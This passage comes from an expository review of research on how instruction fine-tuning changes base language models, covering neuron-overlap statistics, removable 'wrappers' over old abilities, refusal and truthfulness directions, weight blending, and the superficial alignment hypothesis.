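| Capitals (a factual task) | 29 of 200 (14.5%) | 58 of 200 (29%) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 39 of 200 (19.5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

At face value, at least 71% of each list is different after tuning. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely replaces the individual neurons. The low overlap for grammar is especially surprising because the base model could already make verbs agree with their subjects, so there was little reason for tuning to change how it did this.

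The overlap is still far above chance. Llama-3.2-1B has 131,072 neurons, so two random lists of 200 would share about 0.3 neurons on average. Even if both lists were drawn from the same three layers, they would share fewer than two on average.

A neuron can also drop off the list without any change to its own weights, because small changes in earlier layers can move it from 150th place to 250th. The overlap therefore doesn't measure how many neurons had their weights changed by tuning.

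More basically, we don't know how much the lists would overlap if tuning had changed nothing. They appear to come from only eight prompts for each model, so a different choice of prompts could produce a rather different list from the same model. Herring and colleagues compared each base model with its tuned version once and don't report the overlap between two runs on the same model.

### How much would two runs of one method agree?

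Short lists of top-ranked components can differ a lot even when the rankings behind them are similar. Suppose the neurons' activation differences follow a bell curve, and two measurements of Llama-3.2-1B correlate at 0.9. A neuron with an extreme value in one measurement would usually have a high value in the other, but so many neurons lie just below the cut-off that the two top-200 lists would share only about 43% of their neurons. At a correlation of 0.7, they would share about 15%.

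The average overlap in Llama-3.2-1B was 14%. If activation differences followed a bell curve, the base and tuned rankings could still correlate at about 0.7, and some of the difference between them could come from the choice of prompts. Real activation differences probably have more extreme values than a bell curve, and a few neurons that stand out clearly would make the lists more stable. We can't get the true correlation from this calculation, but it does show that fairly similar rankings can have a low overlap.

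How researchers compare two lists also matters. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict the next step in simple logic proofs. They extracted circuits from each model, meaning sets of components that are enough to preserve its predictions. They then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero.

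The two models seemed to share most of their top ten attention heads when ties were broken by a fixed rule, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. For groups of connections between components, the overlap was low throughout and sometimes close to that of a random baseline. Whether the models appear to share a circuit can therefore depend on how ties are broken and on whether heads or connections are compared.

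Ties can inflate the overlap. Suppose 40 heads tie for all ten places in both models. A rule that takes the first ten in numerical order picks the same ten in both, so the overlap is 100%, whereas two random sets of ten from the 40 would share 2.5 heads on average. Exact ties are unlikely among the continuous scores that Sun and colleagues and Herring and colleagues used, but near-ties around the cut-off cause a related problem, because small amounts of noise determine which neurons are selected.

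Sun and colleagues report some signs that their results are stable. The pattern of important components hardly changed once they used about 50 prompts. It was also similar whether they used the same prompts or different ones to find the direction and score the components. In the 8B model, KL divergence gave nearly the same results as the internal direction. These checks mostly concern the overall pattern over layers, which is easier to reproduce than a list of individual neurons. When copying and its gradient estimate were used to score the same neurons in the same pair of models, the top 1,000 neurons still differed by 20% to 51%.

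Repeating the training might also put the changes in different places. The distillation study by Yu and colleagues provides partial evidence on this, for individual weights. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B twice with the same teacher but different data. Each run changed about 30% of the weights by more than 0.00001, and about 72% of those also changed by more than that in the other run, 2.4 times as many as expected by chance. Across all their comparisons, which also varied the teacher or the training algorithm, the overlap was 2.3 to 3.1 times the chance level.

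These multiples can't be compared with the overlap in the lists of 200. When each run changes 30% of the weights, even identical sets would overlap only 3.3 times as much as expected by chance, but for a list of 200 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, an overlap of 14% is more than 90 times the chance level. Rounding may also explain part of the agreement between the training runs, because it can make even unrelated runs seem to concentrate their changes in the same small weights.

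Yu and colleagues also trained the model again from the start while allowing only a chosen set of weights to change. Training only the weights that had changed in the full run gave a best average score of 35.1% on two maths contests, almost the same as the 35.5% from training everything. Training an equally large random set gave 32.9%. The weights from the full run were a better choice, but the model could also learn with a largely different set. Agreement between runs would therefore show where training tends to make its changes, but not that it must make them there.

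The missing baseline for the comparison between base and tuned models would be easy to measure. A researcher could collect several hundred prompts for a task, split them randomly into two halves, and list the neurons each half picks out in each model. If two lists from the same model shared 80% of their neurons while the base and tuned lists shared 15%, tuning would clearly have changed which neurons respond, but if the same-model lists shared only 20%, the 15% would mostly reflect noise. Longer lists, or a correlation over all neurons, would make the result depend less on the cut-off.

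## Does fine-tuning rewrite the base model's abilities or add something removable?

Even if we find the parts of a model that carry instruction following, we still don't know what tuning did to the base model's existing abilities. Tuning may have left the base model's computations intact and added a small change that redirects their results. Removing that change would then restore the base model's behavior. Or tuning may have changed the computations themselves, and there would be nothing separate to remove.

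The two explanations predict different results from pruning. If fine-tuning made a small addition in a few neurons, deleting those neurons should remove the new behavior and fully restore the old one. A Llama model pruned this way would again continue "Name three rivers in France" with another quiz question, and its other abilities would match the intact base model's. If fine-tuning rewrote the computations, any deletion that removes the new behavior should damage the old one too. Martra's pruned base and fine-tuned models converged, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because by then both were far worse than the intact base model.

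### Counting a's and adding one

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested these predictions in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using very small models whose abilities they knew in advance. They made some with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The main program counted how often the letter *a* appears in a string. They trained others, with about 3 million weights, on strings from an artificial grammar, where the tasks included counting letters and finding their positions. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*'s instead of *a*'s.

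They also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data. For the grammar models, every string with the shortcut had exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one instead of learning to count b's. Testing the model on strings without the shortcut shows which it did.

The table gives the accuracy of six grammar models after 10,000 steps. All six started from a model that counted a's perfectly but counted b's correctly only 27% of the time, because about one in a thousand of its pretraining examples for this task involved b's.

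| Learning rate | Shortcut in training | Counts a's | Counts b's, shortcut present | Counts b's, shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | never | 9.5 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | always | 15.2 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 0.00001 | never | 10.2 | 79.7 | 99.8 |
| 0.00001 | always | 17.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | never | 29.0 | 29.2 | 51.8 |
| 0.000001 | always | 2.3 | 99.9 | 0 |

The models that always had the shortcut relied on it completely. All six had also become bad at counting a's, so anyone who looked only at their answers would think that tuning had erased the old ability.

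To test whether the old ability to count a's had survived fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues used a version of the signed SNIP score with the loss measured on that task. To remove whatever was blocking this ability, they pruned the neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) with the highest positive total scores.

In the grammar models that had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy on b's. In a Tracr model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60%. Jain and colleagues call the removed part a "wrapper" because it left the old ability in place and only changed what the model did with the result.

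Removing 15 neurons can't teach a model to count, so the original counting ability must have survived fine-tuning. The pruned Tracr models still gave a range of answers, so they weren't raising their scores by always giving the most common number. The researchers could also read the number of a's from the internal states of many fine-tuned grammar models with a simple linear probe. However, the pruning rule needs examples of the old task with correct answers, so it can only find a wrapper if the researcher already knows which ability to look for.

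### When no wrapper formed

Whether a wrapper formed depended on the learning rate and on how many training strings contained the shortcut. In the grammar models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning, the highest rate (a tenth of the pretraining rate) produced a wrapper only if every string contained the shortcut. The middle rate produced one if at least some strings did, and the lowest rate produced one even if none did.

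This makes sense if training finds the easiest solution. Adding one to an existing count is a tiny change that the model can learn in small steps. Without the shortcut, the model has to learn to count b's properly, and large steps can overwrite the old counter along the way. In the Tracr models, the highest learning rate damaged the old counter so badly that further training on a's, at a lower rate, didn't restore it.

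In one partial exception, a grammar model had counted plenty of b's in pretraining and was then fine-tuned at the highest learning rate without the shortcut. Pruning restored some of its ability to count a's. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to suppress its counter for a's, since it could already count b's well.

Jain and colleagues also tried larger models, with 91 million weights, that wrote children's stories. They tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them on stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, 44% to 88% of the models' stories had a twist, depending on how the researchers had tried to remove the twists. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached only 31% after 30 steps and needed 3,000 to reach 81%. This suggests that tuning had mostly hidden the ability. The researchers tested these models with retraining and probes but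 didn't prune them, so their pruning evidence comes only from the smallest models.

### Does this carry over to large models?

Unlike the counting task, instruction tuning trains the model on thousands of different requests, and no single shortcut like "add one" answers them all. The base model can also already read a request and write fluent prose, so it has far more to build on than a model that can barely count b's. Grammar models with relevant experience often kept both abilities. After tuning at the lowest learning rate without the shortcut, a model that had seen many b's in pretraining still counted both letters with at least 99.8% accuracy, so there was no lost ability for pruning to revive.

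A thin change can still be spread across many neurons. The wrapper in the toy models was compact because adding one is simple. In many large models, researchers can drop a random 90% of the weight changes with little loss, so no small set of individual weights holds the gain. In 2024, Lee and colleagues found a thin but widespread change when they studied how DPO makes a model less toxic. The parts that promote toxic text stayed in place, and the model learned many small offsets that bypass them. Pruning a few neurons couldn't remove a change like that, even though the old ability remains intact.

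Before concluding that tuning had rewritten the base model, researchers who found no compact wrapper in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct would also need to check whether the old computations still run.

### What tuning keeps and what it changes

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of check on larger models. It compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions after SFT and after all the tuning stages.

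To locate factual knowledge, researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They gave the model the false statement but replaced its internal state at one layer and one word with the state from the true statement. If this pushes the answer from false towards true, the state at that location carries the relevant fact. Maps of these locations were nearly identical for the base and tuned Llama models, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

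The correlations overstate how close the match is. The researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the result depends mainly on a few strong positions, especially the words that name the city and the country. Two models could match at those positions and still have different weights. A better test was to insert states from the base model into the tuned one. This nearly always worked, so the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts. Inserting the tuned model's states into the base model often failed, which suggests that tuning also added representations that the base model can't use.

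Subtracting a model's average internal state on false statements from its average on true ones gives a direction for truthfulness, which was much the same before and after tuning. In the tuned Llama, the base model's direction separated true statements from false ones about as well as the tuned model's own, within four percentage points on all six test sets.

Refusing harmful requests was different. In each model, the researchers found the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. They then removed it from the tuned Llama's internal states on harmful requests and added it to those states on harmless ones.

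| Direction used in the tuned model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Tuned model's own | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, so tuning seems to have created a new one. The difference is less clear in the SFT model, where adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

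A new direction can still add to the base model's abilities rather than rewrite them. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who found that the tuned model's refusal direction also works in the base model. The base model must therefore already be able to turn this signal into a refusal, and tuning may mainly have taught the model when to produce the signal.

A model's confidence is how much probability it puts on its chosen word. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, adjust confidence without changing which word ranks first. Base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, even though their confidence differed. The cause of this difference in confidence is still unknown.

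These results fit a mixture of the two pictures, in which the fine-tuned model still uses old knowledge and adds some new signals. But Du and colleagues didn't study instruction following itself, because they found it hard to define and to test in a base model.

### Blending the two models

Another way to remove tuning is to turn it down gradually. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, did this with 18 pairs of models, including both small Llama-3.2 models. They built blends with the weights

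θ_λ = θ_base + λΔ

where λ runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the tuned model) in steps of one eighth. They gave each blend 21 language tasks with a few solved examples in the prompt. They also measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0, the open-ended test of instruction following.

| Model | Base, few-shot | Tuned, few-shot | Best blend, few-shot | λ of best blend | Win rate against tuned model's (points) |
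|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 5/8 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 5/8 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |

In 17 of the 18 pairs, some blend of the base and tuned models did better on the few-shot tasks than either model alone. The exception was Mixtral 8x22B, whose base model did best. But the blends that beat both models had lower win rates than the fully tuned models.

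The good scores of the intermediate blends suggest that tuning strengthens or weakens computations that the base and fine-tuned models share. If tuning had replaced the base model's computations with incompatible ones, a model halfway between the two might have been unable to perform either set.

At λ = 5/8, Llama-2-70B lost at most 1% of its win rate. If instruction following depended on a chain of ten changes, each working in proportion to its size, the chain would have kept only (5/8)¹⁰, or 0.9%, of its effect. Tuning therefore seems to change this model more than instruction following requires. If tuning raises the right word's score far above the other words' scores, a smaller change will still leave that word on top.

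We can't tell from this result where the gain is, however, because λ scales every change equally. The trade-off could look the same whether the important changes were in ten neurons or in all of them. We'd also often expect behavior to change gradually when Δ is only a few percent of the weights, so a gradual change is weak evidence against rewriting.

### How little it takes to follow instructions

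The superficial alignment hypothesis is a well-known form of the view that tuning changes a base model only slightly. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after getting good responses from a model tuned on only 1,000 examples. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a dominant view of supervised fine-tuning.

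Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence for the hypothesis in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They tuned Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 good answers without their questions. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons with a normally tuned version, as scored by a judge model, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4%. Training on answers alone can't teach which answer belongs to which question, so the model must have learned that in pretraining.

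They then tuned models on data unsuited to most requests. A model tuned only on maths problems won 23.7% of the comparisons, and one tuned only on poems won 22.9%. Both wrote ordinary prose when asked about something else. The exception was the model tuned on chess games, which won 2.1% and answered nearly everything with a chess game.

Their last experiment used no training at all. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next word by a factor from three handwritten rules, and then rescaled the results so that they added up to 1. The rules were:

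- make it gradually more likely that the answer ends
- penalise words that the answer already contains
- raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular words and symbols by fixed amounts.

Suppose the base model gives a left angle bracket a probability of 0.9 and "The", which would start an answer, a probability of 0.1. A rule with a score of −4 multiplies the bracket's probability by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, which reduces it to 0.016. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 then raises the probability of "The" to 0.86.

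The base model won 24.4% of the comparisons with all three rules, 10.4% without the rule about endings, 14.3% without the penalty on repeated words, and 16.3% without the 15 fixed changes. The rules don't depend on the request, so the content of the answers must have come from the base model.

But 24.4% is well short of equal quality. Hewitt and colleagues chose the rules by hand, and they say that only one of the three answers they print is really good. The rule experiment also used only Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining data may have included instructions. They repeated the tuning experiments on a version of OLMo whose developers hadn't deliberately included instructions in its pretraining data, and got similar results.

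AlpacaEval also rewards generally helpful answers, which are easier to produce than answers that meet an exact demand. The three rules can't make a model write in capitals for one request and avoid commas for the next. According to Sun and colleagues, tuned early neurons create a signal for such an instruction and later parts of the model act on it, which a fixed change to 15 words could not do. Tuning may therefore need only a simple change to make a model answer at all, but a more complex one to make it follow precise instructions.

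### Measuring how much tuning adds

Critics have pointed out that small datasets don't capture all the gains from tuning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tuned models on up to 10,000 examples and found that performance kept rising as a power law, proportional to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples. If b were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would raise the score by about 26%. If tuning taught only a format, we'd expect the gains to level off early.

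Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the dispute measurable. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score, given access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough for many hard tasks.

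No one can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find. A program of only 545 bytes raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on GSM8K from below 30% to 72.2%. So a large gain in arithmetic after tuning, such as the rise from 6% to 34% that Martra measured in Llama-3.2-1B, doesn't prove that the model learned new arithmetic.

Instruction following took more, with the models needing slightly over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best IFEval scores. That is still tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining text. Most of these tests started from checkpoints taken before midtraining, the stage when Olmo 3 is first deliberately trained on instruction data.

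Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared Olmo 3 7B at different stages of training. The pretrained model needed a program of about 3 megabytes to reach its best IFEval score of 68.5%. After tuning, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte hardly improved the score. They conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and tuning makes it easy to reach. They note that the tuning data included the training examples for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect.

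A control in this comparison also supports the earlier concern about IFEval's floor. A randomly initialised network, with no pretraining, scored 26.6% after training on the task examples. The scoring may differ from Martra's, but such a network is very unlikely to have understood the instructions.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the critics by including the target score in their definition. A short program may reach 72%, while the last few points need far more information. But they don't say how short the program or how high the score must be, so their version of the hypothesis would be hard to refute. Their definition is more useful as a measure of how much tuning adds.

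A small amount of information can still spread through the whole network. Fine-tuning every weight on 1.25 megabytes of examples may change billions of weights, even though anyone with the base model and the examples could reproduce the changes. The hypothesis could therefore be entirely right even if pruning finds no small part to remove. For the same reason, it gives no particular reason to expect the changes to be in low-range neurons.

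### Can tuning create new abilities?

The strongest evidence against the view that fine-tuning makes only a thin change to the base model would be a new ability that the base model can't reach at all. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a higher score after SFT or reinforcement learning isn't enough to show such an ability, because the model may only have become more reliable at something it could already do.

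Repeated attempts help to distinguish new abilities from greater reliability. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A tuned model that succeeds on its first try looks far better but may only have become more reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that the advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning often disappears given enough attempts.

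*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) adds evidence from a different intervention. Changing one model's internal states in a direction found in another model improved the first model without any training. This worked best when the first model already had the ability but rarely used it.

There is also evidence that tuning can create new abilities. *Primitives and Paths* describes experiments in which the base model had each skill a task required but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught it combinations that also worked on new tasks. The paper proposes that the effect of tuning depends on what the base model can already do, and that researchers should therefore measure this before tuning.
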